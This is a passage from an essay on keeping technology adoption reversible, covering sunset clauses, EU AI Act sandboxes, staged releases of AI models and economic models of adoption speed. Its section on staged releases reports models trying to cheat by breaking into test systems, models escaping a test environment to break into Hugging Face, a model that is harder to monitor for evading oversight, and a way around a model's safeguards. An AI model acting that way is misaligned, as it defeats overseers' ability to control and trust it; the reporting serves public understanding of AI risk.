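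So those who had invested in the programme made the reversal expensive but did not prevent it. Printed books were still in use, and most schools had never adopted the AI ones. If the original mandate had run for several years, far more teachers would have had to rebuild their lessons, and the publishers would have had more allies. The ministry had no clear plan for ending the programme, so schools that wanted to keep the AI books did not know whether they could pay for them. Companies that lost money will probably ask for longer contracts or guaranteed payments next time, which would make the next trial harder to end.

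In another Korean project, Gyeonggi province spent 35.8 billion won on an AI teaching platform called HiLearning. 이데일리's *358억 들였는데 "거의 안써요"…AI플랫폼 '하이러닝' 존폐기로* (2026) reports that the platform's survival was in doubt by June 2026, after a new education superintendent replaced the one who had built it. The headline includes the comment that people hardly use it. If so, closing it would disrupt few lessons. The money is gone whether or not the platform closes, but officials may find that embarrassing to admit.

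### Copies that nobody can recall

An AI model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone with the file and suitable computers can run the model. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update because it had kept the weights to itself. If it had published them, it could have deleted the file from its own website but not from other people's machines. Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute said of the rollback that with an open model "you can't roll these things back".

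Meta lost control of a model in this way in 2023. It shared the weights of LLaMA, a language model, with approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already made copies and went on sharing them.

A developer can still reduce the use of a published model by releasing a better one, since most people will switch. Websites can stop hosting the old file, and governments can forbid companies to use it. These measures work best when the harm comes from ordinary use, as with a model that flatters too much. They work badly against a few determined people, who will keep the file and ignore the law. Newer models don't make an old one any less capable of helping a criminal, though they may improve the defences against it.

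Copying can also help people go back to an old model. The subscribers who missed GPT-4o could not keep it, because OpenAI held the only copies. If the weights had been public, subscribers could have kept using the model for as long as they had computers to run it. Publishing weights therefore makes it harder to remove a new model but easier to preserve an old one. A developer can keep the ability to withdraw the new model and restore the old one by withholding the new model's weights and storing its predecessor's before a trial.

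### Keeping the old arrangement alive

Legislators often try to keep a decision reversible with a sunset clause, which ends a law or permission on a fixed date unless they renew it. Stockholm's trial ended on the planned day, and the charge stopped. In the United States, a ten-year ban on certain semi-automatic weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it. Other clauses have proved weaker. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave sixteen surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005, but after a short extension Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Britain's income tax returned in 1842 as a three-year measure, and Parliament still renews it each year when it formally expires.

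These examples suggest that a sunset clause is weak once a government depends on what the clause is supposed to end, though a few famous cases can't show how often such clauses work. By 2006 American investigators were using the surveillance powers, and no British chancellor could balance a budget without income tax. A sunset clause still makes supporters win a vote to continue a policy, instead of making opponents win one to end it. But it doesn't preserve the alternative. If the permit for driverless buses expires in 2030 and the town has no bus drivers, councillors will renew it whatever they think of the buses.

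The council therefore has to maintain a fallback, and a fairly small one may be enough. Suppose the full service needs 200 drivers, and each driver can train one recruit on the job in three months, after which the recruit can train others. If the council has kept *k* drivers, the number of months it needs to get back to 200 is roughly

$$3 \log_2\left(\frac{200}{k}\right)$$

With 40 drivers, the wait is about seven months, or nine if training happens in complete three-month rounds. With only five drivers, it is about sixteen months, or eighteen in complete rounds, so cutting the reserve to an eighth roughly doubles the wait. With no drivers, the council has nobody to train recruits and must hire from other towns, which may have dismissed their own drivers. Real recruits would need longer before they could teach, but even a small group of working drivers would be far better than none.

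Companies sometimes offer a temporary fallback of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, business and education customers can turn on some older models for a limited period while they adapt to new ones. This eases a difficult move but gives no lasting way back, because OpenAI decides when the period ends.

Regular practice without AI is a common suggestion for preserving skills. Experts proposed it after the Polish study, along with training and monitoring of doctors' performance, The Decoder reported. But the Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without the software. If they did lose skill, alternating was not enough to protect them. The Norwegians showed no loss after a continuous period without it, so longer blocks of unassisted work may be better than alternate days. Nobody has compared the two schedules directly.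 A hospital could do so by randomly assigning doctors to each and testing everyone without AI several times a year.

Going back also costs money, and the best time to raise it is before the trial, when nobody knows who will want to stop. The council could set aside enough to retrain drivers, break the lease on the new buses and help passengers who had come to depend on the night service. American nuclear operators similarly have to provide funds for dismantling their plants. Paying suppliers for all their losses would be a mistake, because they could then invest as if national adoption were certain and leave the public to cover the losses if it never came. South Korea could have paid publishers a fixed fee to supply a limited number of schools for two years, with an agreed payment if the trial ended early and no promise of a larger market.

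### Refusing to go back

People may refuse to go back because the change was good. Few patients would want surgery without anaesthetic, and it doesn't matter that surgeons have lost the skill of operating without it. On this view, much of what looks like lock-in is just learning, and money spent on keeping the old way available is wasted.

It can be sensible to refuse to go back even if the change was a mistake, as the Polish figures illustrate. Before the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of examinations. Afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3 per cent of examinations with the software and 22.4 per cent without it. If the whole fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent was a loss of skill, they would have done better never to adopt the software, but they were still right to keep using it once they had. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could easily be chance,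 and all the doubts about the study apply here too, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Let *A* be the value of life with the new technology, *B* the value of life before it, and *B*′ the value of life if people gave the technology up now, after old skills have faded and old facilities have been converted to other uses. People will refuse to go back whenever *A* is greater than *B*′, but the change was an improvement only if *A* is greater than *B*. When *B*′ is much lower than *B*, people can have good reason to keep a technology that has made them worse off.

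A refusal to go back is therefore better evidence when the old arrangement is still in good condition. Stockholm's drivers had free roads again when they voted, so *B*′ was close to *B*. The council could run nearly as good a test by keeping drivers on four well-run night routes, at the same fare as the driverless service, and letting passengers choose between the two. If hardly anyone chose the old buses for several years, including people who had gone back to them for a month to check, the council could reasonably stop paying for the reserve. Since the old buses would still be well run, their deterioration couldn't explain the result, although attachment could still explain some of it.

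## Regulatory sandboxes and staged releases of AI models

Few governments or companies test a technology as carefully as this imaginary council could. For AI, they mostly use regulatory sandboxes and staged releases. Both are good at finding faults in a product, but it is less clear that they help people decide whether they want the changes such products bring.

### Inside a European sandbox

Suppose a small firm has written software that ranks people who apply for jobs as bus drivers. The EU's AI Act treats recruitment software as high-risk, so the firm must show that its product meets the Act's requirements before selling it. If it doesn't know how to do that, it can apply to join a sandbox. Article 57 of the Act sets out the main rules, and a test would go roughly like this:

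1. The firm applies to the national authority that runs the sandbox. Nobody has to take part, and small firms get extra help.
2. The firm and the authority agree on a written plan, which fixes what the firm will test, by what method and for how long.
3. The firm develops and tests the software while the authority supervises and advises, paying particular attention to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They may agree to try the software on real applicants, with safeguards.
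4. If a serious risk emerges that the firm cannot reduce, the authority can suspend the test or end it.
5. Afterwards the authority writes a report on what the firm did and learned. The firm can use the report as evidence that its software complies, which should speed up approval.

The authority cannot fine the firm for breaking the Act during the test if the firm follows the plan and the official guidance in good faith. The firm still has to compensate anyone its software harms.

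Firms can also test outside a sandbox. They need no permission under the Act to test a high-risk system in their own laboratory, but Article 60 applies once they try it on real people. The firm must then submit a plan to the market surveillance authority, and if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the plan generally counts as approved. The test can last up to six months and be extended once for up to six more. Participants normally have to consent and can drop out at any time. The firm must also be able to reverse or disregard the software's decisions, so that if it wrongly rejects a job applicant, the employer can still consider her. A firm that tests outside a sandbox doesn't get the guidance, the protection from fines or the final report that a sandbox provides.

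So far Europe has little experience with sandboxes. In August 2025 Spain was the only one of the 27 member states with a working sandbox, according to a count by Deirdre Ahern cited by the European Parliamentary Research Service. Five others were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had not announced any plans. The Act originally gave every member state until 2 August 2026 to have one running. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days before that deadline and moved it to 2 August 2027, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. At the rate METR reported, AI's time horizon could double three more times in the extra year. The omnibus also lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, run a sandbox for the whole EU. In January 2026 the law firm CMS expected it to start in 2028 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*,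 2026).

Sandboxes are meant to produce useful guidance, and Spain's did. It took in 12 high-risk systems, and the Spanish authority used what it learned to write guidelines that other firms can now follow to comply with the Act.

### What sandboxes leave out

Finance has the longest record with sandboxes, because British financial regulators introduced them in 2016. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) describes a study in which firms raised significantly more capital after entering the British sandbox than comparable firms outside it. The regulator's scrutiny may have reassured investors, or the regulator may have admitted firms that investors would have liked anyway. In either case, the extra capital shows only that investors expected a profit. Researchers have also counted patents, but there is little evidence on whether these firms' customers got better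 services.

Supporters of sandboxes also hope that regulators will learn from them. National authorities must send the AI Office a yearly report on incidents, good practice and lessons, which could lead to changes in the rules. Ruschemeier (2024), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, argues that the Act's provisions have weaknesses as a way to help regulators learn. Ranchordas (2021), in *Experimental Regulations for AI*, argues that researchers had paid too little attention to the legal, methodological and ethical problems of sandboxes. In a passage reproduced in ScioWire's *Experimental regulations for ai*, she says that regulators should, in theory, apply experimental rules only to a representative sample of people and have clear objectives against which to judge the results.

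A sandbox that firms join voluntarily is unlikely to meet that standard. Firms join because they want help with compliance, and those with the most doubtful products may stay away. The European Parliamentary Research Service reports a related concern that firms will choose the country with the least strict sandbox. If they do, regulators in strict countries will learn mostly about firms that had little to fear from strict oversight.

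An article from the American think tank Brookings distinguishes sandboxes, which test products, from policy experiments, in which legislators try out a rule for a fixed period and collect data on its costs and benefits. The people applying to drive buses have an interest in both. They want the software to be accurate and fair, which a sandbox can check, but they may also have views on whether employers should let software rank people at all. That question is already settled in a sandbox, because the AI Act allows recruitment software that meets its requirements.

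Even fairness depends on how many employers use the software. Suppose it is accurate on average and treats men and women alike. If only one bus company uses it, an applicant it ranks last can try another company. But if every bus company in the country uses it, she may never get a driving job, because it will rank her last each time. A test with one employer can't show how many people would end up in her position, or whether the rest of the public would find that acceptable.

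Sandbox tests are much easier to reverse. The product usually hasn't reached the market, the authority can end the test, and few people have come to depend on the software. The tests also lead to a real decision, since the firm must still meet the Act's requirements before it can sell the product. But that decision concerns one product under existing law. It doesn't require asking the applicants what they prefer, so the question of whether their later preference should count doesn't arise.

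An authority could easily ask both the successful and the rejected applicants whether they would have preferred a human recruiter, and publish the answers alongside the findings on accuracy. Article 57 doesn't prohibit this. The answers would come from a small group that had been assessed by the software only once, so they couldn't settle whether a country should adopt it. But they could show legislators that a product can comply with every rule and still be unpopular with the people it is used to assess.

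### OpenAI's case for gradual release

Staged release reaches far more people than any sandbox. In 2023, OpenAI argued that a gradual transition would let people "personally experience the benefits and downsides of these systems" while society and AI developed together. It hoped people would work out what they want while the stakes are low, which comes close to the idea of an informed preference. It said it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because its releases were helping criminals or speeding up an unsafe race. It also called for public consultation on major decisions.

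OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) argues more generally that releasing a model "aids rather than opposes safety". The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive suddenly, which would mean developers could practise for that moment only by treating today's models with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, with the first AGI as one point along it. In that case, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from how people use the current one.

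The argument is strong for faults, because users try things that no tester would think of, and similar faults often recur in the next model. It is less convincing about what people want. Even if OpenAI is right that the technology will improve smoothly, the effects on daily life could still come abruptly, for instance when software becomes cheap enough to replace a whole occupation. A bus driver who has used a chatbot for three years to help with her letters still doesn't know what it is like to live in a town that needs no drivers.

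In the same essay, OpenAI predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ more from today's world than today's world does from that of the 1500s. Someone in 1500 could have tried each new device for a few months and judged it sensibly, yet still have had no idea whether she wanted to live in the twenty-first century.

### From nine months to a single day

OpenAI first staged a release in 2019, with its language model GPT-2. In February it published a much smaller version and withheld the full model for fear of malicious use, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It released a medium version in May and a larger one in August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2* (2019). The full version, with about 1.5 billion weights, came last. The whole process took nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

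OpenAI and its research partners spent that time studying how people might misuse the model and how society might benefit from it. In August OpenAI said that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the version already released, could still change its plan for the last stage. By the time OpenAI was ready for that stage, other groups had released larger models, so holding back GPT-2 no longer offered much protection. OpenAI kept to its original plan anyway, because it wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

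In 2022, Stability AI planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages. It first let people use the model on a hosted service and intended to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked the weights after 12 days, which ended the first stage before the company chose to.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled people. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, and said it would need better safeguards before offering models of this class widely.

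On 2 June Anthropic announced an expansion to about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries (9to5Mac, 2026). A week later it released Fable 5 to the public. Fable has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic kept for vetted users, but it passes risky requests on subjects such as hacking and biology to a weaker model (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*). Before releasing Fable, Anthropic can have learned very little from the organisations that joined in June.

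The next case was GPT-5.6. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but at the US government's request it began on 26 June with only about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The general release followed on 9 July, according to OpenAI's list of releases. On 6 August, free ChatGPT users got Luna, the smallest of the three versions, as their standard model, as OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced.

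OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got it a day later, but only in the parts of the product meant for longer tasks and programming, according to Notebookcheck. On 7 October, paying customers began to get a related model, GPT-6 Sol, in ordinary conversations. Free users began to get the smaller GPT-6 Luna the next day, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*.

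| Release | First stage | Later stage | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small version, February 2019 | Full version, November 2019 | about 9 months |
| Mythos Preview to Fable 5 | About 50 organisations, 7 April 2026 | General public, 9 June 2026 | 63 days |
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 companies, 26 June 2026 | General release, 9 July 2026 | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected organisations, 3 September 2026 | Plus subscribers, 4 September 2026 | 1 day |

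The table makes recent developers look more careless than they were. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 once it had published the weights, whereas the developers of the 2026 models kept their weights private and so had less need to wait. The gaps also leave out work done before the first stage. OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the first companies got it, and it delayed the first stage of Astra's release for weeks.

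A short gap between stages still limits what anyone can learn from one before the next begins. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* estimates that substantial research on a model's effects on society takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years. The gap between GPT-5.6's first stage and its general release was too short even for an experiment like the four-week break from Facebook.

The time between generations of models is also short. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available 56 days before Astra. Free users had GPT-5.6 Luna as their standard model for 63 days before its successor began rolling out. A family that wanted to know whether the model had made their children more curious or more dependent would have had nine weeks to find out, mostly during the summer holidays or the first weeks of term.

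### Who took part, and what developers measured

The first users of Mythos Preview were mostly security teams, who were supposed to use it to protect their systems. The first stage did a good deal to serve that aim. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious weaknesses, including one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed that flaw. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers could have started looking for such flaws on the same day as defenders.

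Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned from the project. The deadline, 6 July, was four weeks after Fable 5's public release. Anthropic could use early findings in deciding to release the model, but outsiders had no assurance of seeing them before the release.

The first stage also tested a different product from the one the public received. Security teams used the model's hacking skills, which Fable's safeguards were meant to keep from ordinary users. Anthropic tested the safeguards separately by having its own staff and outside experts try to get past them. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic executive, told Axios that the filters would at first redirect some harmless scientific and security questions, and that the company expected this to happen less as testing continued after launch. So Anthropic left some of its learning about ordinary use until after the public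 release.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it would use the limited release to check whether its safeguards prevented misuse and whether legitimate users could still work without too many refusals and delays. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports mainly on tests the company ran before releasing Astra. In one set, testers tried to trick the models into helping with prohibited hacking. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of these requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none.

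Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI called the decline serious but released the model, noting that Astra still seemed to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the limited release would also give the company time to add computing capacity, because Astra is a very large model.

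These are sensible things to measure if the purpose is to stop people from misusing a model, but they don't show whether ordinary users like how their work, friendships or schools are changing. The people in the first stage were also a poor sample for finding that out. A bank that gets the best available tool for protecting its computers before its competitors do has good reason to welcome it.

Developers learn something about ordinary users from how often they return and which answers they prefer. This evidence is weakest when the product has shaped the preference. In 2025, for example, trial users of GPT-4o liked the update that flattered them. A developer would have trouble telling satisfied users from dependent ones by counting hours of use.

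Some restrictions may never lift, so they aren't stages of a wider release. Since October 2026 Anthropic has offered security professionals three levels of access to advanced hacking abilities, depending on their work. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced security features to a small group of testers at first, with wider access only for defensive work. The aim is to give such abilities permanently to some people and withhold them from others, so it makes little sense to ask when everyone will get them.

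### What has actually stopped a release

Staged release depends on somebody halting the next stage if the evidence is bad. OpenAI has shown that it will delay a model for security reasons. In July 2026 it disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some model training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it strengthened its defences. It held back some of the largest training runs for longer.

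OpenAI then concluded that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can discover unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help. The framework required OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before release, and the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to do so. The delay is better evidence than any promise that OpenAI's rules can slow a release. But the warning came from an accident and the company's own tests, not from people's experience with an earlier model.

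*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that on 12 June, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some Anthropic employees, so the company turned the models off for everybody. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company replied that the method was narrow, that it also worked on rival models, and that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases.

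Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that in late June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored Fable worldwide. It also promised to let federal authorities test future models before release.

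The episode was reassuring about whether a company can reverse a release. Anthropic switched off Fable within hours, and customers could still use the older Claude Opus 4.8. But Fable, like the flattering update to GPT-4o, had been public for only a few days. The same order a year later would have been much more disruptive, and less useful if other companies were by then offering models with similar abilities.

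All of these decisions concerned hacking. In their announcements, neither company named a level of job losses, loneliness or public opposition at which it would hold back the next model. Without such a threshold, a developer could collect good evidence about how people's lives were changing but have no procedure for acting on it. Setting a threshold would be hard, because job losses have many causes and no company sees all of them. But a company could at least say which findings would make it pause, as OpenAI did in general terms for GPT-2.

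### Competition and the length of each stage

Developers have reasonable arguments for moving quickly from one stage to the next. OpenAI points out that no evaluation can cover every product, attack and use, so some problems will appear only after release. Waiting also denies a model's benefits to people who could have used it. When the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6, OpenAI complained that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others. Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos to spread soon whatever it did. If so, people may simply encounter the same abilities elsewhere during a long first stage at one company, possibly without safeguards.

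They could also object that it is unfair to judge staged release by the gap between two groups of customers. On this view, the trial is the whole series of models, which by late 2026 had lasted about four years since the launch of ChatGPT. Hundreds of millions of people now have experience of talking to an AI system, which no one had in 2019. They have used that experience to choose among products, and some successfully demanded that OpenAI bring back GPT-4o. Such experience is much better than none, and this is probably the best argument that gradual release has informed people's preferences.

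But a long series of releases isn't necessarily a long trial. Nearly everyone got the models at about the same time, so researchers have no comparison group and can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of everything else that happened over four years. No one asked the public whether to continue. People could stop using ChatGPT themselves, but they still had to live with its use by their employers and their children's classmates.

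Critics doubt that the wish to learn determines how fast companies release models. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* notes that learning from products already in use fits well with OpenAI's commercial strategy. It also reports an objection from Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. He argues that the gradual release of GPT-2 was already an example of learning step by step, and that many safety experts valued its caution given what people knew then. If Brundage is right, OpenAI had already practised a slower form of gradual release before it gave up its theory of sudden progress.

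The timing of recent releases gives the critics some support. OpenAI launched Astra in the same week that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models. Anthropic released Fable 5 just over a week after filing confidentially for a stock-market listing, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). Companies are also racing Chinese developers whose models anyone can download, as Axios notes in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

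Customers also press companies to release models faster. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that the staggered release of Astra frustrated so many users that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised. OpenAI also gave paying customers extra use of its products for each day they waited, whereas no company compensates people for getting a model before anyone has studied its effects.

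None of this proves that competition determined a particular release date. Several launches can fall in one week by chance, and Penn said that Anthropic released Fable when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards. OpenAI also spent weeks on Astra's safeguards, which is evidence against the view that companies release everything as soon as they can. Most likely, companies will delay a model to fix a danger they have found, at least if it is serious, but competition keeps them from waiting long in case there are dangers they haven't found.

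This would be true even if every company wanted to wait. Suppose two developers both want to spend three months watching how a new model affects people. If only one waits, it loses customers to the other, so each has a reason to release at once. In 2019 OpenAI could let others overtake GPT-2 because it had no chatbot subscribers to lose.

An outside rule that applies to both developers can remove this problem. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before wider release. The scheme's purpose is security, and 30 days is too short to learn much about a model's effects on daily life. But the restriction on GPT-5.6 showed that a government can get a leading company to accept a gap it would not have chosen.

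Companies could learn more from their existing staged releases. OpenAI began giving GPT-6 to paying customers one day before free users, and the two groups got different models. Comparing them would reveal almost nothing about the effects of GPT-6, since people who pay for ChatGPT differ from those who don't in income, work and enthusiasm. If OpenAI instead gave the new model to a randomly chosen tenth of the users who agreed to take part, and waited three months before releasing it to the rest, independent researchers could compare the two groups' work, mood and schooling, and ask both groups what they wanted. Randomly selecting whole schools or workplaces could also capture some of the effects that people have on one another. Neither approach would show the effects on wages across an occupation.

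## How fast to adopt while still learning

Anyone who introduces a technology in stages has to decide how large each stage should be and how long to wait before the next. A longer wait gives people more time to discover harms, but it also postpones the benefits. Since 2023, several economists have modeled this choice. They disagree about the best speed, mainly because they disagree about whether people can discover the harms of AI without using it widely.

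### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose the council is considering a permanent contract for driverless buses and thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that they will suit the town. The contract will be worth €10 million over its life if they do, and will cost the town €8 million if they don't. On average, signing is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = €2.8 million, so if the council had to decide now or never, it would sign.

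But a neighbouring town is already trying the same buses and will know within a year whether they work. The council can wait for the result and sign only if the buses work. It would lose a year of benefits, so the contract would then be worth, say, €9 million. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 9 = €5.4 million on average, which is €2.6 million more than signing now. That difference is the option value of not having signed yet.

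Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out this reasoning in 1974, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. They were writing about irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on unspoilt land. They showed that even someone who cares only about the average outcome should hold back if she can't undo the decision and expects to learn more.

The €2.6 million would disappear if the neighbour's results were worthless, or if the council planned to sign regardless of them. It would also shrink if the council could cancel the contract cheaply. In *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, Tewari (2026) cites a related warning from management research that a series of steps preserves an option only if the decision-maker can really stop, can lose only a limited amount, and still has a real decision to make later.

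The council also benefits when a neighbouring town tries the buses first. But if every town waits, nobody learns how the buses work in service.

### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. They assume that society learns about this danger as time passes, however many people use the technology. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. They give the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

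Let *μ* be the current probability that a disaster will ever come, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming. If *μ*₀ is the probability at the start, then after *t* years without a disaster it has fallen to

$$\mu(t) = \frac{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t}}{\mu_0 e^{-\lambda t} + 1 - \mu_0}$$

A sector should switch once the extra output outweighs the danger of getting stuck. If *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are what it can produce with the new and old technology, *η* is the chance that it can't switch back, and *K* is what it would lose in total by being stuck, the condition is

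$$Q_N - Q_O > \mu \lambda \eta K$$

As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and the new technology pulls further ahead, so more sectors switch. The sectors that could do the most damage switch last. Adoption generally starts slowly and speeds up once people are fairly sure the technology is safe.

In one numerical example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. It does damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

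Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons to adopt a more capable technology more slowly. It does more damage when people misuse it, so getting stuck with it is worse. Its benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. This result holds only when the potential damage is large. If a sector's damage would be smaller than its output, faster improvement is a reason to switch sooner.

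Solving their equations year by year shows that the results depend heavily on the assumption about learning. No sector should adopt the slower-improving technology for the first 18 years, or the faster-improving one for the first 9. This is partly because the old and new technologies start out equally good, so early adopters would gain little. But the estimated chance of a disaster also falls from 20 to 9 per cent over those 18 years, even though nobody is using the technology.

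Acemoglu and Lensman justify the assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is reasonable for some dangers. For example, Anthropic learned what Mythos Preview could do to other people's software before it released the model to the public. The argument is much less plausible for effects on wages, friendships or what teenagers learn at school. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people something, but leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

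The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrations, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Their calculation also requires the new technology to improve more slowly than the rate at which people discount the future, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 per cent a year. It therefore can't represent an AI boom in which output grew by 10 or 20 per cent a year.

Their other main finding depends less on the numbers. Companies adopt too fast if they bear only part of the damage, and they may also adopt in the wrong order. A social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, even though the damage to democracy would make it one of the last uses a careful society would allow. A tax that differed by sector could correct this but would require detailed knowledge of the damage in each one. A cruder policy is to let the less dangerous sectors choose freely and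 bar the others until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a regulatory sandbox, though it has little in common with the supervised tests in the EU's AI Act.

### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that harm comes to light only through use and that wider use reveals it sooner. Waiting then postpones the benefits without revealing any harms. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, says that the harms from misinformation, disrupted education and the replacement of workers are hard to assess without releasing AI on the market. A pause makes sense only if people can use it to learn about such harms.

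Gans's model has two periods. In the first, a planner chooses what share *x* of full adoption to allow. Full adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period. The technology is harmful with probability *μ*, in which case full adoption also does damage *d* in each period, where *d* is larger than *b*. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out by the end of the first period with probability *x*, so at half of full adoption she has an even chance of finding out. She values the second period at *δ* times the first.

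Suppose that she can reverse the adoption. If she discovers harm, she stops and gets nothing in the second period. If she doesn't, she adopts fully, either because the technology is safe or because she has missed the harm. Her expected value is

$$V(x) = x(b - \mu d) + \delta\left[(1-\mu)b - \mu(1-x)(d-b)\right]$$

With *b* = 1, *d* = 3, *μ* = 0.3 and *δ* = 0.9, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.64*x*, which is largest at *x* = 1. She should adopt fully at once, which gives a value of 0.73. If the technology is harmful, she suffers one bad period and then switches it off.

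If she can't reverse the adoption, there is an extra cost. With probability *μx* she discovers harm, and she is then stuck with the share *x* that she has already adopted. This subtracts *δμx*²(*d* − *b*), which leaves 0.09 + 0.64*x* − 0.54*x*². The value is highest at

$$x = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{b - \mu d}{2\delta\mu(d-b)}$$

or about 0.59. Starting at that level is worth 0.28, compared with 0.19 for full adoption and 0.09 for waiting one period and then adopting. The planner gives up some early benefit to limit what she will be stuck with, but still adopts enough to have a good chance of finding out.

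The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities of harm. The second column shows what she would do if she could learn nothing.

| Chance of harm | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | adopt fully | adopt fully | adopt fully |
| 30% | adopt fully | adopt fully | adopt 59% |
| 35% | adopt nothing | adopt fully | adopt 46% |
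| 45% | adopt nothing | adopt fully | adopt nothing |

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimist more cautious and a moderate pessimist bolder. At 30 per cent, a planner who could learn nothing would adopt everything, and at 35 per cent nothing. Once they can learn by doing, both should adopt about half. Being able to go back makes a larger difference. With these numbers, irreversible adoption is worth starting only if the chance of harm is below about 37 per cent. The limit for reversible adoption is

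$$\mu \le \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}$$

which is about 49 per cent. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in this denominator, which would raise the limit to 90 per cent, and also misprints the best level of irreversible adoption. Both formulas above follow from the payoffs.) The version that Gans (2025) published in the journal *Economic Policy* likewise concludes that learning by doing generally favours faster adoption, especially if it is reversible.

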